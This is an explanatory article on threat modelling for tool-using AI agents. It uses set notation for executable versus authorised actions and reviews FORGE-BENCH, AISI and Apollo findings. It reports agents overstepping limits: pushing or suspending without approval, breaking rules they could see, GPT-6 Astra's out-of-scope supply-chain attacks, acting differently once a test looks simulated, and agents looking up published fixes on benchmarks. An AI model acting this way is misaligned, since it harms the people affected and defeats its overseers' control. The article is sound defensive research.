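# Threat modelling for tool-using AI agents: the conditions that make unauthorised action possible

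## How a tool-using agent acts and when an action is unauthorised

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, search databases and shop on websites. An agent with access to a mailbox can delete the mail, whereas a chatbot can only give a wrong answer. Much of agent safety therefore depends on preventing unauthorised actions, meaning actions that the people entitled to decide have not allowed for the task.

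Threat modelling is a software security practice that engineers can use to look for possible unauthorised actions by an agent before they happen. An agent can complete an unauthorised action only if its tools, permissions, communication channels, infrastructure and oversight leave that action possible. An enabling condition is a feature of this set-up without which a given unauthorised action could not succeed. Engineers can search for enabling conditions without first determining the agent's goals, but they do need to know how the agent acts and who can authorise its actions.

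### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works through an example in which a user asks for a diagram in a project's documentation. The harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls and controls what input it receives, first assembles a list of text to send to the model. The list holds general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the folders and network access open to the agent, any standing instructions from the user's files, the current working folder and, at the end, the request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

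A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. The prompt gives each tool's name, a short description and its parameters. Codex's default tool is a shell, which runs the kind of commands a programmer types at a terminal. The model replies either with a final message for the user or with a tool call, a structured piece of text that gives the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. In Bolin's example, the call asks the shell to print the documentation file. Nothing outside the model changes until the harness reads the call and runs the command. The harness then adds the output to the list under the same identifier and sends the longer list back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message for the user and the turn ends. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness replaces the list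 with a shorter one when it gets too long. How much of its instructions the model still has late in a task therefore depends partly on what the harness kept.

A harness can check a model's proposed tool call before running it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness designed to do this. It returns malformed calls to the model with an error. It compares every other call with a policy, then allows it, denies it, or asks for confirmation. Only allowed and confirmed calls run. The harness adds their results and a notice of each refusal to the prompt, and the model may then propose something else.

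Other harnesses check less. The Codex sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, covers only the built-in shell. External tools, which users usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits. The model's prompt describes the sandbox rules, but that description cannot block an action by itself. Jin and colleagues build their system on the assumption that natural-language instructions are not a reliable security boundary.

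Many calls go on to another system, such as a database or a code-hosting service, that requires a credential. The tool or the harness attaches this credential, which is a key, token or password that the system accepts as proof of identity or authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that anyone who holds a simple key can use it, and that the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. The review separates authentication, which establishes who is making the request, from authorisation, which determines whether policy and delegated authority cover it. An agent can pass authentication with a valid token and still lack authority for what it is about to do. The receiving system applies its own rules, performs or refuses the operation, and sends back a result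 that becomes part of the next prompt.

### Who can authorise what

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority an action relies on. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers: the human user, the deploying organisation, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool endpoint.

In one view, the user is the source of legitimate authority, and every later action should trace back to the user. The deploying organisation chooses the model and tools, supplies the credentials and sets policy. A user's request is not enough to authorise an action, because the organisation's policy may prohibit it, and a connected tool is not enough either, because that user may have no right to use it. Both limits apply when an employee asks a company's agent to export the payroll.

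The main agent breaks the task into steps and may hand some of them to sub-agents, which are model-driven workers that can have separate memories and credentials. No agent can pass on more authority than it received, and an agent's decision to call a tool is only a proposal that another part of the system must check. The endpoint is the database, file system, website or other service that performs the operation. If an outside company owns the endpoint, neither the user nor the deploying organisation can waive that company's rules.

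Delegation in real deployments is often more complicated than a chain. It can branch and merge, and a sub-agent may receive only a partial description of the task that omits the user's limits.

### Executable actions minus authorised ones

Let s stand for the state of the system at a given moment: the files, the connected tools, the permissions in force, the approvals so far. A_exec(s) is the set of actions that the technical set-up would let the agent complete in that state, and A_auth(s) is the set that the people entitled to decide have allowed. The unauthorised actions open to the agent are then

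A_exec(s) − A_auth(s),

that is, everything in A_exec(s) that is not also in A_auth(s). The notation follows Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, who use it in a set of experiments called FORGE-BENCH.

Any unauthorised action that an agent completes must have been in A_exec(s) − A_auth(s) at the time, since the set-up would otherwise have stopped it. If this set is empty, the agent cannot complete an unauthorised action, whatever the model is inclined to do. If it is not empty, how often the model takes such actions depends on its propensity to do so. The reverse difference, A_auth(s) − A_exec(s), contains the actions that people want but the set-up blocks, and each one gives somebody a reason to ask for wider access.

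A user asks a coding agent to find out why a program crashes, and says it should only read the repository, which holds the project's code and history. The harness uses a token created for an earlier job, and the token also permits writing.

| Action | Executable? | Authorised? | In A_exec(s) − A_auth(s)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Push a changed file to the repository | Yes | No, the user ruled it out | Yes |
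| Read a second repository that the token also opens | Yes | Nobody said | Depends on how one reads silence |
| Change the company's billing details | No, the token does not reach them | No | No |

The user's instruction is in the prompt and never reaches the code-hosting service. If the agent pushes a change, the service receives a well-formed request with a valid token and accepts it. Ying and colleagues call this type of violation authorisation escalation, in which authority to inspect or prepare turns into authority to execute.

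The company can remove the push from A_exec(s) by issuing a read-only token, so that the service refuses the push. It can also run the harness in a read-only mode, such as Agentao's, which denies any call without a read-only label before checking the more permissive rules. This protection depends on the labelling. A shell can print or overwrite a file, so a harness that labels whole tools has to either withhold the shell or allow both uses.

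Both sets also change while the agent works. Bolin notes that MCP servers can change the tools they offer mid-conversation, which can enlarge A_exec(s). A user can shrink A_auth(s) by telling the agent to stop. The agent then loses its authority to publish, even though the publishing tool still works, and Ying and colleagues count publishing after a stop signal as a violation in itself.

### Considering, attempting and completing

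Suppose the coding agent finds the bug and writes in its reasoning that pushing a fix would take a moment. It has then considered an unauthorised action. If it emits a call to push, it has attempted the action, but it has completed it only when the service records the change.

Ying and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for completed unauthorised actions. Under their definition, it occurs when the action a_t at some step t lies outside A_auth(s_t), the action changes the externally observable state (Δ(s_t, a_t) ≠ ∅), and no prevention mechanism interrupts that change. Unsafe thoughts and attempts that the system safely blocks do not qualify.

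An investigator can apply this definition to system records without relying on the model's account of itself, but the definition has two drawbacks. First, it excludes blocked attempts. Each one is a sign of what the model might do if the block failed, so an operator has good reason to log them separately. Second, it may miss unauthorised reads, because an agent can open a confidential file without changing the file system. Surapani and colleagues hold that reads need authorisation just as writes do, and Ying and colleagues themselves list access to resources outside the task among their violations. A threat model should therefore specify that the "observable state" includes what the agent has obtained as well as what it has altered.

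### Three senses of "unauthorised"

To use the set notation, somebody must be able to write down A_auth(s). Researchers can do this in an experiment because they wrote the policy. In ordinary use, people call three rather different situations "unauthorised".

The plainest is express prohibition, as when the user says to read and not to write. Disagreement is then mostly about facts.

More often, the action lies outside the task but nobody mentioned it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets". The user hasn't said whether that includes closing duplicates or writing to the customers who filed them. The request gives a goal but lacks what they call an authorisation envelope, an explicit statement of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and further delegation. The model has to infer these limits, and two sensible managers might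 infer different ones. An agent that treats silence as refusal would keep interrupting its user, while one that treats it as consent would decide for itself what it may do. For threat modelling, treating silence as refusal seems the better default, because listing a harmless action as unauthorised leads only to a short discussion, while an action left off the list may go unnoticed until it happens.

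The hardest case is when the user and the operator allow an action but the owner of the system it touches does not. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon's site at a user's request. According to The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not permitted in the store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. Amazon could cite the 2016 Power Ventures decision, discussed in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their credentials.

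A district judge barred the Assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August, in the first federal appellate ruling on agents that act for users on online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions from them, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the statute might expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

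The ruling is narrow. The court found "little to no existing caselaw" on ascribing responsibility for such agents, in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case. The court did not decide what would follow if a provider had more control over its agent, and it said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a federal judge had trimmed Amazon's amended complaint but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

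The Ninth Circuit found that one statute was unlikely to apply to Perplexity on the facts before it, but it did not find that Amazon had consented. Perplexity says internet users have a right to choose whatever AI they want, which amounts to denying that the site's owner is entitled to decide at all. Set notation cannot settle that dispute, but a threat model can record, for each action, whether the user, the deploying organisation and the system's owner have each allowed it, and treat legal liability as a separate question.

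### What threat modelling is

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The representation is often a data-flow diagram, but a whiteboard sketch is enough. The team answers four questions: what it is working on, what could go wrong, how it will respond, and whether it did a good enough job.

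Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, developed the questions between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that "working on" is better than "building" because "building" draws people into re-examining everything that already exists, even though changes to finished parts are the most expensive. For the coding agent, the answer to "What are we working on?" might be a sketch of the user, the harness, the token and the code-hosting service, with arrows for the requests and results that pass between them.

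Shostack keeps the question "What can go wrong?" deliberately broad so that people without security training can answer it. For an agent, the answer is the set of actions it can execute but is not authorised to take, A_exec(s) − A_auth(s), with doubtful cases marked as doubtful. The Manifesto warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries, which applies well to agents because a helpful agent with a fix ready and a token with write access can make an unwanted push to the repository without any attacker or ill will in the model.

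Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. A read-only token eliminates the risk of the push, and a confirmation prompt mitigates it. The company might accept that the agent can read the second repository if nothing in it is sensitive, and a written note of that choice and the reason for it is a useful product of the exercise. The company could transfer a risk through, for instance, a contract that makes the agent's supplier bear the loss.

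Shostack's last question is whether the team did a good job, while the Manifesto asks whether the job was "good enough". Shostack thinks the Manifesto's wording suits organisations that are just starting but draws attention away from the longer term. For the coding agent, someone can easily answer part of the question by attempting a push to a test branch with the agent's own token and seeing whether the service refuses. The test needs repeating whenever anyone connects a tool or widens a token's permissions, since either change can add actions to A_exec(s) while the diagram on file stays the same.

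## Conditions or intent: which explains unauthorised action

The coding agent with a leftover token that permits writing might push a change to the repository for several unrelated reasons. A project file may contain text that the agent treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The agent may misread a request to explain a crash as a request to fix it. It may push despite a limit the user set in its prompt, in order to get the program working. Or it may malfunction and issue a push command instead of a print command. People would speak of intent in perhaps one of these cases, but the code-hosting service receives and accepts the same request in all of them.

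A read-only token stops the push in every case, which is the main argument for starting a threat model from conditions. Let V be the event that the agent completes the push, and O the event that the route is open. Since a push cannot succeed over a closed route,

Pr(V) = Pr(O) × Pr(V | O).

The four causes all contribute to Pr(V | O). Suppose, for illustration, that each leads to a push in 1% of tasks and that they never coincide, so Pr(V | O) is 4%. A developer who trains the model never to obey injected text eliminates one cause and lowers Pr(V | O) to 3%. A company that issues a read-only token reduces Pr(V) to zero without needing to know how many causes there are.

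The argument is incomplete because it covers only one route at a time. If the push is refused, an agent that misread its task will probably report the refusal and stop, but an agent determined to get the program working may look for another way to deliver the fix, such as a second token in a configuration file. Blocking the push helps in both cases, but how much depends on which other routes are open and how persistently the model searches for them. The cause therefore still matters wherever some routes stay open, as they do in most useful systems.

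### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used similar reasoning to build a framework for policymakers. They separate a model's capabilities and propensities, which they call intrinsic, from extrinsic factors that the people deploying it can change. The extrinsic factors in their framework are deployment context, affordances and permissions.

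The deployment context combines a use and an environment. A model that transliterates archival documents for an army and a model that runs inside the same army's targeting system share an environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. A malfunction in such a context is no more likely than elsewhere, but its effects would be severe, and features such as complexity or a short time to respond make it likely to spread. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would refuse deployment whatever the benefits.

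Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access, a mailbox or the ability to run code. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to ask whether the task needs each one, and then to list every action it would make possible, including the harmful ones. For the coding agent, that list would be long for a shell. Permissions narrow the list, and they advise keeping these to the minimum the task needs, a rule known as least privilege. Deployers should also weigh the loss of human oversight that wider permissions would bring, since an agent that is allowed to run any code can do so without its user knowing.

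Stix and colleagues use "permission" to mean what an agent's developers authorise it to do, whereas engineers usually mean what an access-control system allows an identity to do. The difference affects their example of an agent that can read a social media site but has no permission to publish. If the site blocks the agent's posts, publishing is outside A_exec(s), the set of actions the set-up would let the agent complete. If the prohibition is only stated in the prompt, publishing is still executable but unauthorised. A threat model has to record which case applies.

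Stix and colleagues call a framework built on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal", but set it aside because they think policymakers could not act on it yet. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, covers scheming, persuasion and offensive cyber skills, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes behaviours such as seeking power and resisting changes to goals. Researchers also disagree about the component skills, for instance whether an AI system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes dangerous.

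Thresholds are also unsettled. Anthropic defined one of its thresholds by whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind defined a comparable one by how far AI had sped up AI development. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control. Several moderate capabilities might also combine into a dangerous one, which thresholds for single capabilities would miss.

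These reasons are strongest for the catastrophes that Stix and colleagues have in mind. They reserve "loss of control" for events above roughly $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US homeland security assessment. They class today's incidents as "Deviation", including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database against instructions. Any coding agent can push to a repository, so explaining an unauthorised push doesn't require a theory of dangerous capabilities. The case for starting from conditions is simpler at this scale because the routes are easy to inspect and several causes can lead an agent to take the same route.

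Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, presents the framework as a complement to research on capabilities. Stix and colleagues expect the framework to weaken over time for two reasons. Every restriction makes a system less useful, so as models improve, companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to grant wider access. More advanced systems may also persuade people to give them more access, or get round the restrictions in unforeseen ways.

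The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several OpenAI models the task of taking over part of a hardened, simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to intrusions, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Because the task was authorised, the result is evidence of capability, not of an inclination to break rules.

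Even so, the result suggests that mapping the conditions requires taking the model into account. All three models had the same network and starting access, yet two could carry out actions that the third could not. A_exec(s) therefore depends on the agent's abilities as well as the set-up. A company that switches to a stronger model may enlarge this set without changing a tool or a token, so it has the same reason to repeat its tests as a company that has just connected a new tool. Simple, well-enforced restrictions should be less vulnerable to stronger models than complicated ones. For example, a service that refuses all writes from a token gives a stronger model much less to exploit than a network of servers does.

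### Separating the open route from the missing limit

Stix and colleagues argue for their framework but do not test it experimentally. Ying and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, ran the FORGE-BENCH experiments on the narrower question of what makes an agent cross a limit when it has a legitimate task and no attacker is present. They tested five models in 1,800 runs across 16 kinds of work, from sorting a mailbox to rolling back a failed software release. The agents worked in a simulated environment in which the same action in the same state always had the same result. A program checked the state of the environment to decide whether a violation had occurred.

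Ying and colleagues switched three factors on and off. Goal pressure added urgency to the prompt, such as an approaching release window, without changing what the agent was allowed to do. Under constraint degradation, the harness replaced the history after a fixed turn with a summary that kept the objective and progress but left out the limits. Unsafe opportunity gave the agent a new tool after it had taken the authorised steps. The tool could carry out a prohibited action, but a safe way to finish remained available.

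The main experiment tested all eight combinations of these factors in six domains, with five models and five repetitions per model, for 1,200 runs in total. The table pools the two levels of goal pressure.

| Limits in the agent's context | Prohibited action executable | Runs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view | No | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Dropped | No | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| In view | Yes | 300 | 28 | 9.33% |
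| Dropped | Yes | 300 | 165 | 55% |

The two zero violation rates confirm only that the simulator worked as designed. Ying and colleagues built the no-opportunity condition so that A_exec(s) − A_auth(s) was empty, which made a violation impossible in those 600 runs. This design also accounts for part of the "super-additive" interaction of 45.7 percentage points that they report between dropped limits and opportunity. Because both no-opportunity rates were fixed at zero, that figure is just the difference between the other two rates, 55% and 9.33%.

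Ying and colleagues' secondary measure is more useful here. It counts the runs in which an agent skipped a required check, confirmation or wait. This happened in 30.6% of the 1,200 runs, almost twice the overall violation rate of 16.08%, and the researchers attribute many of the extra cases to runs without an executable prohibited action. Agents were careless in those runs too, but their carelessness could not cause an external effect. The argument from conditions predicts this pattern, though the study could have found otherwise.

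The experiment does measure the effect of dropping the limits when the route is open, which raises the violation rate from 9.33% to 55%. The 9.33% is an average across domains, but all 28 of its violations came from one domain, artifact recovery, in which the agent may use only its own laboratory's resources to recover something and must report the task as blocked if the documented checks fail. The published totals imply this. Artifact recovery produced 78 violations, and only 50 of its runs combined an open route with dropped limits, so at least 28 violations must have occurred with the limits in view, and the whole experiment contained only 28 of that kind.

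When the route was open and the limits were in view, agents broke the rule in 56% of the artifact-recovery runs and in none of the 250 runs in the other five domains. The wording of the limits may explain the difference. The artifact-recovery limit is a general rule about whose resources the agent may use, whereas the mailbox and release limits name the prohibited act, such as deleting a message or publishing. An agent has to work out that an outside registry falls under the general rule. This explanation is a guess from a handful of examples, but it would be easy to test, and it matters to anyone who relies on broad instructions such as "stay in scope".

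Goal pressure seems to have made a difference mainly when the agent could no longer see its limits. With the route open and the limits no longer visible to the agent, pressure raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. The effect varied by model. The rate for gpt-5.6-luna rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, while the rate for minimax-m2.7 fell slightly, but each of those rates comes from only 30 runs. With the limits visible, the published totals imply 13 violations in 150 runs at low pressure and 15 in 150 at high pressure. Across all conditions, pressure raised the rate from 14.5% to 17.7%, but half of the runs in that average could not have contained a violation.

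### Putting the limits back

Ying and colleagues then tested the most dangerous combination (high pressure, dropped limits and an open route) in ten new domains. The agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 20% in a task about granting access to 100% in the production-rollback task. The researchers repeated all 250 runs with the original instructions in view throughout and everything else unchanged, and recorded no violations.

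This is good evidence that the missing limits caused the violations in those ten domains, because the tools and the pressure stayed the same. It does not show that visible limits are sufficient in general, because the domains with the 0% result differ from those with the 9.33% result and do not include artifact recovery. Ying and colleagues at one point describe the loss of limits as necessary for a violation, but their own 28 cases contradict this.

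A further comparison tested whether shortening an agent's history is dangerous in itself. The agents committed no violations in 100 runs with the full history, none in 100 runs with a summary that kept the limits, and 87 in 100 runs with a summary that omitted them. Ying and colleagues ran new tests only for the summary that kept the limits and reused earlier runs for the other two groups. They had also chosen the four domains with the highest violation rates in the ten-domain test, so 87% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The contrast with 0% is still informative, and the remedy is easy to apply because a harness can shorten the history by any amount if it keeps the limits intact.

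The summaries removed the operator's limits and also changed other parts of the task. In the production-rollback task, the operator asked the agent to inspect a failed deployment and prepare a rollback plan, but not to execute it. In the summary, the objective became recovering the production system, and a direct rollback target was listed as available. When the limits were restored but the wider objective was kept, the tested agent asked for approval, so restoring the limits was enough to prevent the violation. Still, part of the 87% may reflect the rewritten goal as well as the missing rule.

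These percentages are not estimates of the rates to expect in deployment. Ying and colleagues deliberately left the limits out of the summaries, and they did not measure how often working harnesses do this by accident. The simulated tools also appeared when unauthorised action would be most useful.

The word "violation" also covers two different situations. In the runs with dropped limits, the agent received the rule at the start, but by the decisive turn it was in nearly the same position as an agent that had never been told. The 55% therefore mostly measures how models act when their instructions don't address the action. In the 28 artifact-recovery cases, the agent still had the rule in front of it and broke it. An incident log would record the same unauthorised effect for both, but the fixes differ. A better summary does nothing about an agent that breaks a rule it can see, whereas a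 service that refuses the request stops both kinds of violation.

Ying and colleagues call every one of these completed violations "loss of control", a definition that would include an agent deleting three emails without approval. The definition that Stix and colleagues use excludes a case in which an agent deleted a company's whole production database. Findings about how often loss of control occurs in FORGE-BENCH therefore don't apply directly to the catastrophes for which Apollo designed its framework, though both pieces of work support checking what an agent can execute.

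### How much depends on the model

FORGE-BENCH also contains the clearest evidence that conditions alone do not explain unauthorised action. In the ten-domain test, every model had the same tools, summaries and pressure, and the violation rates were as follows.

| Model | Violations in 50 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| hy4-preview | 15 | 30% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 21 | 42% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 31 | 62% |
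| deepseek-v4-flash | 42 | 84% |
| minimax-m2.7 | 46 | 92% |

In a content-moderation task, Ying and colleagues gave two models the same summary, which said that the accounts behind an abuse campaign were "ready for enforcement". The original instruction had forbidden suspensions, but neither model could still read it. Both models drafted a recommendation. Then hy4-preview asked the policy lead for approval, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts. The models differed in what they did by default when they could see neither permission nor a prohibition.

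The models differ more sharply in the artifact-recovery runs, because there they could see the rule. The totals for each model imply that deepseek-v4-flash and minimax-m2.7 broke it in all ten runs each and gpt-5.6-luna in eight of ten, while hy4-preview and glm-5.3-flash never broke it in their 20 combined runs. These are small numbers from one simulated task. But all five models had the same set-up, so the remaining explanation for the gap is their differing propensity to break the rule.

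AISI found a similar spread among OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 28 September 2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on, and the targets were outside the scope of the security test the model had been given. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

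Conditions shaped those figures too. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and the simulated targets were within the agent's reach. Requests for approval received an automated reply telling the agent to use its best judgement. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and sometimes took this reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering "no" might have lowered Astra's rate, but would not have affected the two older models, which never asked for permission.

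AISI also tried narrower instructions, which confined the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, according to Help Net Security. This is a second case, with a different model and laboratory, in which an agent crossed a clearly stated limit. It is another reason not to generalise from the 0% that Ying and colleagues found when they restored the limits.

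The published results do not support giving each model a single propensity for unauthorised action that a buyer could look up. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's simulation, however, Sol did better than Astra.

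Sol's figures vary just as widely. Besides the 48% and the 6.3%, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted an out-of-scope or prohibited action in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, and that every model AISI tested did so at least some of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and an attempt is not a completed attack. Any estimate of how often Sol exceeds its authority will depend heavily on who ran the test and in what setting. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it with a related caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

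Simulation adds further doubt because a model may behave differently once it notices signs that its environment is simulated. AISI names this as its main limitation. Anthropic met the same difficulty when it ran a simulated replay of an incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at what the company calls "concerning rates". In every case, they took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. In a real system, they might have held back, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation and acted anyway.

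Some evidence comes from outside simulation. AISI reviewed 122 runs of a cyber evaluation after agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It identified 19 out-of-scope actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two in a single run. Differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap, because this was an incident and not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that differences between models also appear outside artificial tests.

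### What conditions settle and what propensity settles

Conditions determine whether a particular unauthorised action can happen. An engineer who has confirmed that the code-hosting service refuses writes from the agent's token can rule out a push with that token, whether the attempt comes from an injected instruction or from a model with a 92% violation rate on a benchmark. This holds only for that route, and only until somebody changes the service or the token, or the model becomes able to get round the refusal. Knowing that a route is open is much less informative, because the model may still never use it. In the main FORGE-BENCH experiment, five of the six domains had a violation rate of zero when the limits were in view.

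Propensity settles how often an agent uses the routes that stay open, and therefore how much harm to expect from them. If an agent meets the same opening in n tasks and takes it with probability p each time, independently, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 1%, the chance of at least one unauthorised action over 100 tasks is about 63%. A model with p = 0.1% reduces that to about 10%, but over 1,000 tasks its chance is also about 63%. If the company could not tolerate the action even once, a low propensity mostly delays it, and closing the route is worth considerable inconvenience. A model with a lower propensity may be enough when the action is easy to reverse.

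Conditions and intent are not independent. For example, a summary that omits the rules is part of the set-up, and an engineer can find and fix it. But it is not strictly an enabling condition, since some agents broke the rules while they could still read them. It changes how often the model takes an action that was already possible. Goal pressure and an approval channel that never refuses have the same kind of effect. A threat model should list them all separately from the open routes that make a violation possible, because fixing these features makes a violation less likely but not impossible.

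Much of the difficulty arises when authorised and unauthorised actions need the same access. An assistant that archives mail on request needs permission to archive, and ordinary mailbox permissions can't limit it to the messages its user had in mind. The company can still reduce the unauthorised actions available to the assistant, for instance by withholding permanent deletion. To prevent those that remain possible, it depends on the model, on instructions that stay in the model's context and name the prohibited act, and on whoever checks the action before it takes effect. Propensity tests are most useful for these remaining actions, provided that the testers use the assistant's own tools and tasks, given how much Sol's results varied between settings.

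## Tools and what they can do in combination

An engineer looking for open routes can start with the agent's tool list. Because the agent acts only through its tools, connecting or removing one changes A_exec(s), the set of actions open to it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code-execution tool with the right tokens. Any one of these is enough, but an engineer reading the tool names would think of Drive only at the first.

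### Narrow and general tools

A narrow tool does one job with fixed arguments. If a tool takes an order number and returns a delivery date, an engineer can work out everything the agent could do with it. A general tool accepts open-ended input. A shell runs any command, and a browser opens any page and clicks any button, so either one lets the agent use nearly everything its account can reach, including files and services unrelated to the task.

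Agents use some of these extra routes heavily. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on known bugs from public software projects. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's own published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Web access had unintentionally given the agents a way to look up the answers. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

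A narrow tool may also run inside a program with much wider reach. According to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a local server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) "runs with your user account permissions". A note-taking server may offer the agent only two functions, but its code could read any file the user can, so the tool stays narrow only if that code is correct and not malicious.

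Even when a narrow tool works as intended, its effect can vary from call to call. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) classifies 24 office tools, of which 14 only read and 10 change something. Sending an email may affect a colleague or an outsider, depending on the recipient named in the call. The effect of cancelling a meeting depends on who was invited, and a check has to look that up because the call doesn't list the invitees.

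### How many tools act

Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, has made the largest count of agent tools so far. He searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through MCP, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and unstarred projects, he had a language model discard entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

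The model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 81% of them. Stein estimated use by matching 3,854 of the servers to download figures from two public software registries.

| Type of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
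|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools are a minority of published tools but account for most downloads, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. General-purpose tools make up 14.3% of all tools but 45.4% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action tools. The generality label is less reliable, since human checkers agreed with it 72% of the time.

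The download figures count installations, so they do not show that 65% of tool calls change something. Stein counts each download once for every tool on the server, so downloading a server with six writing tools and four reading tools adds six to the action count even if the user only ever reads. This matters less for threat modelling than for a study of behaviour, because an installed tool adds to A_exec(s) whether or not the agent calls it. A larger problem is that the figures leave out companies' private tools and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, and lean towards software developers, who may be trying tools out.

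### Tools as rules

A standard tool definition explains how to call the tool but not what must be true beforehand or what will be true afterwards. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) adds this information in a "contract" that lists what a tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and, optionally, what it costs. For example, a tool that updates a calendar requires an event's identifier, produces a changed event and carries a high risk label. The idea comes from STRIPS, an early automated planning system.

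With contracts of this kind, an engineer can calculate what a set of tools makes possible. Let C_0 be the facts the agent starts with. At each step, add the effects of every tool whose preconditions are all in the set already:

C_(i+1) = C_i ∪ {effects of each tool whose preconditions all lie in C_i}.

The calculation stops when a step adds nothing new. The final set, called the closure, contains everything the agent could bring about with those tools from that starting point.

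Suppose an office assistant has three tools. The company has decided that a certain confidential document must not leave the building.

- read_file: {file name} → {document text}
- find_contact: {client's name} → {client's address}
- send_email: {document text, client's address} → {document disclosed}

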